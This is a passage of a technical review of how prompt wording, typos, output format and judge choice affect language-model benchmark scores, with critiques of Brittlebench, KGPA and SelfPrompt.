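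A lenient judge could also make a model look stable, since a judge that accepted every answer would produce a standard deviation of zero. The students' marks largely rule this out for the multiple-choice tests, where the judge agreed with the majority of the students with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 to 1.00 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On NarrativeQA, kappa was only 0.67, and the students agreed with one another about as poorly, so the improvement there is less certain.

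Leniency is a bigger risk when the judge has no correct answer to compare with. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) warns that such judges tend to accept wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges that seem to have relied on their own knowledge accepted 18% to 55% of wrong answers at their default setting. But judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on legal statutes, the judge wrongly rejected answers in 10.8% of cases and wrongly accepted them in 0.9%.

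Judges are sensitive to prompts too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". It also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself without rewording. Beyond this baseline, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points on factual statements and 18.1 points on ratings of summary coherence.

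These judges had no answer key, so their task was harder than Hua and colleagues' matching task. A study that uses one judge prompt throughout also avoids most of the problem, because the judge's prompt stays the same when the tested model's prompt changes. Two research groups that word their judge prompts differently could still get different scores for the same answers.

Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as judge barely changed Hua and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, except for Gemini's own answers. The standard deviation for those answers fell from 0.020 to 0.005, so most of their apparent sensitivity came from the judge.

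### When the format is part of the task

Developers often ask models to reply in JSON, a strict format of named fields that other software can read. A correct answer in the wrong format is a failure for these developers.

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer school maths problems in JSON. It got 95.7% of the problems right, but none of its replies was valid JSON because it wrapped each one in the marks that display text as code. An LLM judge would presumably have scored the model at about 96%, while software that reads only bare JSON could not have used any of the replies. A developer could fix this by having the software strip the marks. Galeone and colleagues instead rewrote the prompt with their company's own optimiser, which raised the share of replies that were both correct and valid to 95.2%. Their starting prompt was deliberately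 minimal, so revising it by hand might also have raised that share well above zero.

A benchmark can measure correctness and layout separately. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on seven tasks, requesting answers in five formats, including JSON and labelled lines. The study reports the gap between the best and worst formats for accuracy and for parseability, which is the share of replies from which the scoring program could extract an answer.

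| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

When asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with code marks. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and it marked 0.7% of the total correct. Because most of the questions have two to five options, this score is almost no evidence of what Phi-4 knows.

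Mehta found a correlation of 0.83 between parseability and accuracy and concluded that many of the score changes come from unreadable output. Part of that correlation results from the scoring rule, which counts unreadable replies as wrong, so accuracy can never exceed parseability. The limit of 24 tokens per reply may also have widened the gaps between formats, since one format asked the model to reason before answering and a wordy model could reach the limit before it gave an answer. Still, Qwen's small gaps show that a model could handle all five formats within that limit.

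Newer models have less trouble producing valid layouts. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested could produce valid JSON, but the best model filled in only 83.0% of the values correctly when working from text. Software can also force a model to follow a layout by blocking any token that would break it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that in small models this can replace an obvious failure with a wrong answer in a valid layout, which is harder to catch.

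Benchmarks still differ in how they handle a reply that the scoring program can't read. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts it as wrong, on the grounds that following the requested format is partly a matter of following instructions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) passes an unreadable multiple-choice reply to an LLM judge and leaves it out of the score if the judge can't settle it either. Leaving replies out can inflate the score of a model that rambles mainly on questions it can't answer. The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark also records whether a rule or a judge settled each answer, so readers can calculate the score with unreadable replies counted as wrong.

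## Brittlebench: separating wording from difficulty

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested paraphrases, along with typos and stray characters, which the templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* did not have. They also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others.

The first version of the Brittlebench paper, from February 2026, reported losses of up to about 12%. In the October 2026 version, the abstract gives a figure of about 21%, but the conclusion still gives 12%.

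### Four groups of changes

| Group | What changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted function words, merged or split words, extra spaces between words or around punctuation |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or new lines before and after the prompt |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

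The main results come from six multiple-choice exams: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Two other benchmarks, HumanEval (writing short Python functions) and GSM8K (school maths problems), need longer answers.

The earlier check, in which a language model found five damaged questions among 2,400, covered the four riskiest word-level changes. Three people rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, with some deliberately bad ones mixed in, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.962 between original and altered prompts, measured by a program that turns text into numbers. This adds little evidence that the meaning was preserved, because Chiang and Lee found that such programs can score antonyms about as high as synonyms.

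### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model answers two items, each worded four ways. It gets item A right in all four wordings and item B right in two.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Item B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model is right in six of the eight cells, or 75%. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the variance of the eight results is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Some of this variance comes from B being harder than A, and the rest comes from B's result depending on the wording.

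To separate the two, let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which the model gets item i right, and p̄ the average of those shares over all items. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\; p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

The first term on the right equals the mean of pᵢ² minus p̄², and the second equals p̄ minus the mean of pᵢ². The pᵢ² terms cancel, which leaves p̄ − p̄², the total.

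In the example, each item's share is 0.25 away from the average of 0.75, so difficulty contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. Wording contributes nothing for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, an average of 0.125. The brittleness score is the wording part divided by the total, 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds. To score a model on several exams, Romanou and colleagues add up the wording parts and the totals separately before dividing.

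Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than about 25% in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. If a model gets 55% of answers right and half its variance comes from wording, two wordings picked at random will produce one right and one wrong answer on about a quarter of the items.

The score is easy to misread because it is a ratio. If a model always gets 99 of 100 items right and gets the last one right in half the wordings, its brittleness is about 50%. If a second model always gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and the other 10 change with the wording, its brittleness is only 10%, though ten times as many of its answers are unstable. The first model scores higher because its total variance is so small that one unstable item accounts for half of it.

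Wording caused over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA but a smaller share on the other four exams. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now perform about equally well on the material in MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness to wording. That is plausible for MMLU. GPQA is hard for the smaller open models, so guessing could also explain its result. If a model answered at random each time, its accuracy would not differ consistently between items, and its brittleness would be close to 100%.

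### Why one run gives an upper bound

Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, because software usually picks each word partly at random. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once. If a model had a 50% chance of getting item B right whatever the wording, its four results could match those in the table, and the formula would attribute all of B's variation to wording.

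With qⱼ as the chance of a right answer under wording j and q̄ as the average over wordings, the variance within one item is

$$\bar q(1-\bar q) = \operatorname{Var}_j(q_j) + \operatorname{mean}_j\; q_j(1-q_j)$$

The first term is the true effect of wording. The second is randomness between runs, which is zero only if the model's result never changes when the prompt stays the same. A single run measures only their sum, so the published share is the most that wording could account for. Running each wording several times would separate the two terms but would take several times as much compute.

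The paper is inconsistent on how much this matters. An appendix treats the answers as free of randomness, but the main text says randomness can't be ruled out. Claude ran at a temperature of zero, which should remove most of the randomness from its answers.

In another respect, the score is too low because it counts only changes between right and wrong answers. Unlike POSIX, it misses a switch from one wrong answer to another. The score also depends on which perturbations are used, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

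### How far accuracy fell

Each figure below is the loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in its group, averaged over the six exams. The prompts had no demonstrations.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
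| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |

Claude's largest word-level drop, 6.49 points, came from extra spaces between words. Typos lowered its score by 4.28 points and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19. The average drop across the six word-level changes was 3.22 points, about half the largest. The word-level group also contains twice as many changes as the paraphrase group, which gives it more chances to produce a large drop.

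The exams also differ a lot. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six exams to get 95% confidence intervals for the word-level loss, which were 4.08 to 17.22 points for GPT-5 and 4.22 to 10.12 for Claude. These intervals overlap, so the table is weak evidence that GPT-5 handles untidy text worse than Claude.

Typos and deleted words lowered GPT-5's score by 8 or 9 points. Oddly, almost every other change lowered it by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, even one as slight as adding a space beside each punctuation mark. Only padding did not lower the score. Paraphrasing might lower it if GPT-5 had memorised the exam questions, but adding a persona leaves the question intact and still lowered the score by 4.01 points. The loss was nearly the same for most changes, so I suspect the batches of runs differed in some way, though the paper mentions no such difference.

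Combining changes can lower accuracy far more than a single change does. Some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU accuracy by up to about 45 points, and the order in which the researchers applied the changes affected the result.

### From 12% to 21%

Romanou and colleagues don't explain why their headline figure rose, but a second set of results for the open models suggests a reason. These results appear to come from the paper's first version, and they use the standard implementation of each exam in lm-evaluation-harness, the evaluation software on which Brittlebench is built. For multiple-choice exams, that implementation usually compares the probabilities of the options. The largest loss without demonstrations was 11.92 points, for Qwen3 4B with added new lines, which fits the original 12%.

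For the October results, the models had to write out the letter of their answer, and the scoring program accepted it only from inside an answer tag. The figures for the open models changed:

| Model | Word-level, standard scoring | Word-level, October | Padding, standard scoring | Padding, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.25 | 7.49 | 7.25 | 6.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.20 | 7.08 | 6.92 | 10.51 |
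| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 9.42 | 4.37 | 21.61 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.52 | 7.54 | 10.69 | 5.41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.85 | 16.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.17 | 9.27 | 11.92 | 7.17 |

The word-level, padding and paraphrase figures for Claude and GPT-5 are the same in both sets. This supports the idea that only the open models' scoring changed, since companies often withhold option probabilities for closed models.

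The padding losses seem to come from the scoring. Llama 3.1 8B's loss is five times as large in the October results, while Qwen3 32B's is half as large. With quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.87% without demonstrations and 10.67% with them. Guessing would score roughly 20% to 25% on these exams, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the 10.67%. The scoring program probably found no tag to read in many of the replies. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, comparing option probabilities exaggerated the effect of a new template. Here, scoring written answers produced the larger loss for some models because the rule for reading them was strict.

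This also casts doubt on the finding that demonstrations make models more brittle. Demonstrations raised clean accuracy, but when they were included, padding lowered accuracy by as much as 27.34 points. PromptRobust and POSIX both found that demonstrations usually reduced sensitivity, and an unread tag could explain why the results differ.

Word-level changes lowered the scores of all six open models by 4 to 8 points under the standard scoring and by 7 to 10 points in the October results. The standard scoring compares option probabilities and doesn't look for an answer tag, so missing tags can't have caused the losses under it. Much of those losses may come from the large number of typos in Brittlebench's default setting.

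The results on longer answers are even less reliable. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. HumanEval prompts contain code, and in Python a stray space or a misspelled function name can break an otherwise correct program. The meaning check covered 2,400 questions, which is 100 for each of four changes on six exams, so it apparently did not include HumanEval.

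On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.75% with clean prompts and 65.58% with augmented ones. The scoring program probably missed many correct answers to the clean prompts, because an added persona is unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic by about 12 points.

### Changed rankings

A single change altered the open models' ranking in 63% of cases, which include those where only two neighbouring models swapped places. Three of the six models had average scores within 2 points of one another under the standard scoring.

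The rank correlations are more informative. A correlation of 1 means the models stay in the same order, and one swap between neighbours among six models gives 0.94. Typos gave an average of 0.82 without demonstrations and 0.95 with them. The lower figure is about what would result if the first and second models swapped places, the third and fourth did too, and so did the fifth and sixth. Padding with new lines disturbed the order most, giving 0.63 without demonstrations and 0.74 with them, but these are also the results that the tag problem could have affected most.

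### More reasoning

Romanou and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason in writing before it answered. They compared these answers with direct ones under three word-level changes: typos, deleted function words and extra spaces.

| | Clean | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Written reasoning first | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points, or about 15%. With roughly 84,000 questions, the reduction is statistically significant, but it would matter little in practice.

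In the main results, the same three changes lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.11 points, nearly twice the loss in the reasoning study's direct-answer figures. The reasoning study differs in two ways. It seems to pool all the questions, which gives the most weight to MMLU, the largest exam, and it leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer. Either difference could explain the smaller loss. If the second does, part of Claude's apparent sensitivity to typos is a failure to use the tag.

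To find out when reasoning helps, the researchers had GPT-5 grade Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100. Altered prompts lowered the grades by about 2 to 3 points, and reasoning that came with a correct answer tended to get higher grades. They conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the altered prompt hasn't made the reasoning itself worse. However, GPT-5 had the correct answer while grading. The researchers told it to ignore whether Claude was right, but it may still have given lower grades to reasoning that led to the wrong option.

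### Agreement with the scoring objection

Hua and colleagues concluded that modern models are robust to wording, while Romanou and colleagues concluded that even frontier models are brittle. Their results on paraphrases mostly agree, with the exception of GPT-5. The worst paraphrase lowered the scores of Claude and the six open models by 0 to 1.18 points, and some paraphrases raised the open models' scores. Both studies used GPT-4o to write the new versions. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may rephrase questions in more standard English, which is easier for other models. Neither study therefore shows how well models handle the different ways people would phrase a question.

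The studies also turn out to be closer on individual questions than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues reported Fleiss' kappa for the agreement across 12 templates. Kappa and brittleness both compare variation within items with total variation, so one can be converted into the other. For n wordings,

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\kappa)$$

In the example with items A and B, kappa is 0.11, and the formula gives ¾ × 0.89 = two thirds, as before. The kappas in *Flaw or Artifact?* range from 0.67 to 0.79, which corresponds to brittleness of 19% to 30%, and Brittlebench's figure for Claude and GPT-5 is a little over 25%. *Flaw or Artifact?* interprets such numbers as a sign of stability, while Brittlebench interprets them as a sign of fragility.

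The results for open models still differ widely, at about 50% in Brittlebench and 22% to 30% for Gemma 2. Brittlebench changes the questions more harshly, and people, rather than a program that reads tags, marked the answers behind the kappas. Nobody has yet separated these two causes. Doing so would require a judge, or a few students, to mark the replies to misspelled and padded questions.

### Results on newer models

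*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reported larger losses from far fewer typos. This team, which is different from the one behind PromptRobust, changed one letter in 10% of the words, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. They tested models on GSM8K and three sets of reading and common-sense questions.

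| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 lost more points with reasoning than without it, the opposite of the Claude result. The GPT-5.4 runs used only 100 items, so the gap between the two settings is uncertain, but a loss of 9 to 15 points is too large to be due to chance.

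Rigid scoring can't easily explain the drop in accuracy either. The team also inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which hardly affected the four open models they tested. Under the same scoring rule, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with fillers, but to 56.9% with swapped letters.

More seriously, the typos may have changed the meaning of the questions. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K. If a swap turns 48 apples into 84, the correct answer changes, and a model that reasons correctly from 84 will be marked wrong. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of mathematical expressions for this reason.

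The August study hints that typos in numbers cause much of the loss in accuracy. In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.8% to 51.8% with neighbouring-key typos and to 42.0% with swapped letters. In a separate controlled experiment with the same model, test and share of altered words, it fell from 69.4% to only 64.2% and 68.2% respectively. The paper describes the typos in that experiment as preserving the meaning. If that means the numbers stayed intact, most of the loss in the main test came from typos that changed the numbers.

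*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on altered questions about what a program will do and found large differences between models of similar ability. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12% to 79.61%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed above 99%.

 GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, hardly changed either, going from 96.78% to 96.61%.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 open models work out what a user wants from a short message. Among the 28 that did reasonably well on clean messages, typos did the most harm, and lowercasing did none. Qwen2 7B had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 1.3 points. The other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points. These figures come from 500 messages with one random set of typos, so the exact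 order could change. Still, they are evidence against the view of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that robustness largely comes with mastery of a task, at least for typos.

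## SelfPrompt and KGPA: facts from specialist fields

AdvGLUE, PromptRobust and DecodingTrust barely test specialist knowledge. In most of their items, a model judges whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another, which it can do from the given text. PromptRobust also includes MMLU, which covers law, medicine and biology, but it alters only the instruction and leaves the specialist terms and facts in the questions unchanged.

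Some later tests do alter exam questions. Brittlebench adds typos and paraphrases to MMLU, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewrites 100 MMLU questions, some on law and biology, so that they describe a key person or thing without naming it. The 2026 paper has only about 17 questions per subject. Altering exam questions also works only in fields that already have an exam.

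*KGPA* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) built tests from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triplets, and ran them on three OpenAI models. The group's follow-up, *SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used a different filter and score and tested eight models. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

### One triplet, step by step

SelfPrompt's own example is the triplet (Alan Turing, field of work, logic). Both methods treat it in much the same way:

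1. Keep or corrupt the triplet, with equal chances of three outcomes. It may stay true. It may get a wrong entity, as in (Alan Turing, field of work, opera). Or it may get a wrong relation, as in (Alan Turing, position played on team, logic).
2. Turn it into a sentence, either with a template ("[X] works in the field of [Y]") or by having the tested model write one.
3. Give the tested model the sentence and its correct label. Ask it to reword the sentence so that the meaning stays the same but the label comes out wrong. Some runs include demonstrations of such rewrites.
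4. Filter out bad rewrites.
5. Have the same model label the original and the rewritten sentence as true, entity error or relation error. Any other reply counts as wrong.

SelfPrompt filters for fluency and similarity. Fluency depends on perplexity, P, which is high when a language model finds the sentence hard to predict:

$$\text{fluency} = \frac{1-e^{-5/L}}{1-e^{-5}}, \qquad L = \ln(P + e - 1)$$

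A perfectly predictable sentence scores 1. The threshold of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 74.

For similarity, a program turns both sentences into lists of numbers and calculates the cosine, c, of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e^{5c}-e^{-5}}{e^{5}-e^{-5}}$$

The threshold here is 0.60, which sounds lenient but requires a cosine of about 0.90.

KGPA has the tested model give its own rewrite a score from −1 to 1, called LLMScore. In the main tests, KGPA replaces any rewrite that scores below 0.92 with the original sentence but still treats that sentence as an altered one.

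### Accuracy in three fields

SelfPrompt takes its facts from T-REx (general facts from Wikipedia), UMLS (medical concepts) and WikiBio (biology). The table gives accuracy on clean and altered sentences for five of the eight models, averaged over four set-ups with 1,000 altered sentences each. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | T-REx | UMLS | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 56.0% → 53.2% | 43.0% → 40.4% | 44.0% → 40.4% |
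| Gemma 2 9B | 63.3% → 59.2% | 43.1% → 38.2% | 44.9% → 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% → 30.8% | 33.1% → 32.7% | 30.3% → 31.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% → 60.0% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 49.3% → 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% → 47.3% | 48.6% → 44.2% | 46.9% → 49.2% |

Four of these models did clearly worse on medicine and biology than on general facts, even before any rewriting. Llama 3.1 was at about chance level everywhere.

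Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, because a false sentence can often be corrected in more than one way. A model that has learned the relevant fact can therefore still pick the wrong kind of error. In SelfPrompt's instruction, "Albert Einstein disproved the Theory of Relativity" is an example of a relation error, but the sentence would also become true if it named a theory that Einstein did disprove.

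On T-REx, the Gemma 2 9B model had a higher robustness score than the 2B model in all four set-ups, but on UMLS and WikiBio, the 2B model scored higher in three of the four. Pei and colleagues suggest that small models understand specialist text less well, so misleading statements affect them less.

The 9B model lost more points than the 2B model in every field: 4.1 against 2.8 on T-REx, 4.9 against 2.6 on UMLS, and 4.7 against 3.6 on WikiBio. On general facts, it led by 7 points on clean sentences, so it was still ahead after rewriting. In medicine and biology, it led by at most 1 point, and the 2B model finished slightly ahead. SelfPrompt's score rises with accuracy on the rewritten sentences, so the models' ranking on that score also reversed in those two fields.

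### A score that penalises clean accuracy

With C as clean accuracy and A as altered accuracy, the formula is

$$R = \sin\left[\frac{\pi}{2}\,A\left(1-\frac{C^{1.7}}{1.7}\right)\right]$$

The formula is based on the fact that, if two models have the same altered accuracy, the one with the lower clean accuracy has lost less accuracy. But it also lowers the score of a model that has lost none.

| Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Robustness score |
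|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.68 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.61 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.46 |

A model that answers every question correctly, with or without rewriting, scores lower than one that gets 30% of its answers wrong in both cases. It also scores slightly lower than a model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. Random guessing scores 0.46, and the Gemma and Phi models scored between 0.46 and 0.57 on UMLS.

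The formula also explains why Pei and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 as having poor robustness. Rewriting barely changed its accuracy, but that accuracy was already so low that the score had to be low too. A model at chance level has little room to get worse, so neither a low score nor a small drop is evidence about its robustness.

Several published scores don't match the formula's results. In one UMLS set-up, the scores for Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o are identical to those for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3-small, which looks like a copying error. Llama 3.1's accuracies in that set-up give a score of 0.44, but the published score is 0.54.

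### KGPA's attack success rates

KGPA reports attack success rates instead, and adds a second general source, Google-RE, which covers people's births and deaths. Nearly all its published accuracies fit a test of 104 sentences per set-up, so it is possible to recover the counts. These are for sentences made from templates, with a demonstration in the attack:

| Source | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
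|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 13 of 31 (42%) | 4 of 64 (6%) | 16 of 64 (25%) |
| Google-RE | 18 of 46 (39%) | 10 of 63 (16%) | 20 of 55 (36%) |
| UMLS | 6 of 26 (23%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| WikiBio | 4 of 9 (44%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |

The first number in each cell is the drop in correctly labelled sentences after rewriting, and the second is how many clean sentences the model labelled correctly.

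Pei and colleagues rank GPT-4-turbo as the most robust, followed by GPT-4o and then GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4-turbo leads in every row, but GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo on UMLS. GPT-3.5-turbo's figures are hard to interpret because it labelled only 9 of the 104 clean biology sentences correctly, while guessing would get about 35. KGPA's instruction names the three labels without explaining them, so the model may have misunderstood them or replied in some other form.

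GPT-4-turbo's reported attack success rate on T-REx is inconsistent with its accuracy scores. Its accuracy fell from 0.606 on clean prompts to 0.567 on altered ones, a relative drop of 6.4%. Any wrong answers that became right would have offset some of the losses, so the attack success rate must be at least 0.064, but the paper gives 0.048. The researchers attribute the difference to randomness in the model's responses, but randomness can't explain it, because the minimum holds for any single set of answers.

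According to the paper's appendix, the 0.048 is an average over three set-ups, with rates of 0.063, 0.062 and 0.018, while the two accuracies come from only the first set-up. Across all three, the rate amounts to a net loss of 9 correct answers out of 184.

KGPA defines the attack success rate in the usual way, but in nearly every set-up the published figure equals the performance drop rate, which lets answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. The two rates are equal only if no wrong answer becomes right. That is unlikely when a model starts with dozens of wrong answers and has three labels to choose from, so the true attack success rates are probably higher than those published.

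### When each model writes its own test

GPT-4o lost 14.4 points on T-REx, while GPT-4o mini lost only 0.3. Pei and colleagues suggest that the mini model benefited from its later release. But each model is tested on its own rewrites, so weak rewrites make the test easier. GPT-4o may have lost more because it was better at writing misleading sentences, or more likely to change the meaning of the sentences it rewrote.

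On WikiBio, both models did better on the rewritten sentences than on the originals in all four set-ups. The rewriting model has the correct label, so its new sentence may make an error easier to spot. An attack that raises accuracy is a poor test of resistance to attack. A fairer comparison would test every model on the same rewrites, or test each model on the rewrites produced by all the others.

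KGPA's filter adds to the problem because a strict self-rating sends more original sentences back into the test, and these are no harder than before. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo differed little at thresholds below 0.9. Above 0.9, GPT-4-turbo's attack success rate fell because its altered sentences became closer to the originals. The gap between the two models therefore depends partly on the threshold each applies to its own altered sentences.

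SelfPrompt measures similarity with a separate program, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a rewrite states the same fact. In an invented example, a rewrite changes "Alan Turing works in the field of logic" to "Alan Turing works in the field of logic programming". The sentences share nearly all their words, but the second is false because logic programming emerged after Turing's death. A model that changes its label from "true" to "entity error" is therefore correct, but SelfPrompt marks it wrong. Chiang and Lee's finding that antonyms can score about as high as synonyms raises the same concern.

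The attack instruction makes such changes more likely because it tells the model to write a sentence with the same meaning but a different label, although the label depends on the meaning. The easiest way to get a different label is to change the fact. Neither paper reports that people checked the rewritten sentences.

Both papers validate their measures against assumptions about which models should be more robust. SelfPrompt expects larger models in a series to be more robust on general facts, and treats the T-REx scores as confirmation. When the medicine and biology scores don't follow this pattern, it treats the difference as a discovery about specialist fields. KGPA bases its expected ranking partly on GPT-4 being a paid service, and calls other benchmarks wrong for finding Llama 2 13B less robust than Llama 2 7B. But PromptRobust found that size did not reliably predict robustness. A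 measure that produces the expected ranking could be measuring general ability instead of robustness.

### Missing knowledge and unstable knowledge

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, or because it can't produce the fact when the question has a certain form. More training data could help with the first problem, but the second may need a different remedy. SelfPrompt's average accuracies combine both kinds of error. The attack success rate only partly separates them, because it counts only items that the model first got right, and some of those are lucky guesses. A model that picks one of three labels at random each time would have an attack success rate of 67%.

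*Hallucination-R1* (2026) also studies facts that a model gets right in the original wording but wrong in a paraphrase. It treats this inconsistency as a practical signal of unstable knowledge, because a model's knowledge is hard to determine directly.

Asking about the same fact several times gives better evidence. In *KGLens*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated new questions from triplets about countries, basketball and films. GPT-4o was right every time on 76.1% of the facts and wrong every time on 9.6%, which leaves about 14% unstable. The true share is probably higher, because a single question can't reveal instability and many facts must have come up at most once. Each run had 3,840 questions (60 rounds of 64), but the film graph alone has 8,704 facts.

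Performance also depends on the form of the task. *KGQuiz* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested models in five formats, using triplets from the medical graph UMLS and two general graphs. On medical facts, ChatGPT's performance was 30% lower when it had to correct an error in a chain of facts than when it had to fill in a blank. Correcting the error requires more reasoning, so the drop doesn't come from recall alone. The test covers models from 2023 and earlier.

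Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate stored facts from accessible ones. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of the attempts. They counted it as known if the model passed four questions without the passage, two wordings that asked for one half of the fact and two that asked for the other.

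By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Letting the models reason first reduced the failures to 11% or 12%.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would appear to store 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even if all the tasks were equally hard. In practice the results aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

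Comparing common and rare facts avoids this problem, because the same rules apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from little-read pages. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. This is a reason to expect recall problems in specialist fields, where many facts are rare, though a little-read Wikipedia page is only a rough stand-in for a medical database.

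The direction of a question also affected recall. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the order of the original text and 74% in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when the models were given multiple-choice options, which suggests that they had stored the link but couldn't always produce the answer.

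Rewording alone had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. These tests compared overall performance under two wordings, so losses on some facts could have cancelled out gains on others.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks of meaning. Human reviewers judged about 1,250 pairs and found that 92% to 98% asked for exactly the same thing. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and averaged 37.4% across wordings, but its result changed between wordings on 29.7% of the questions.

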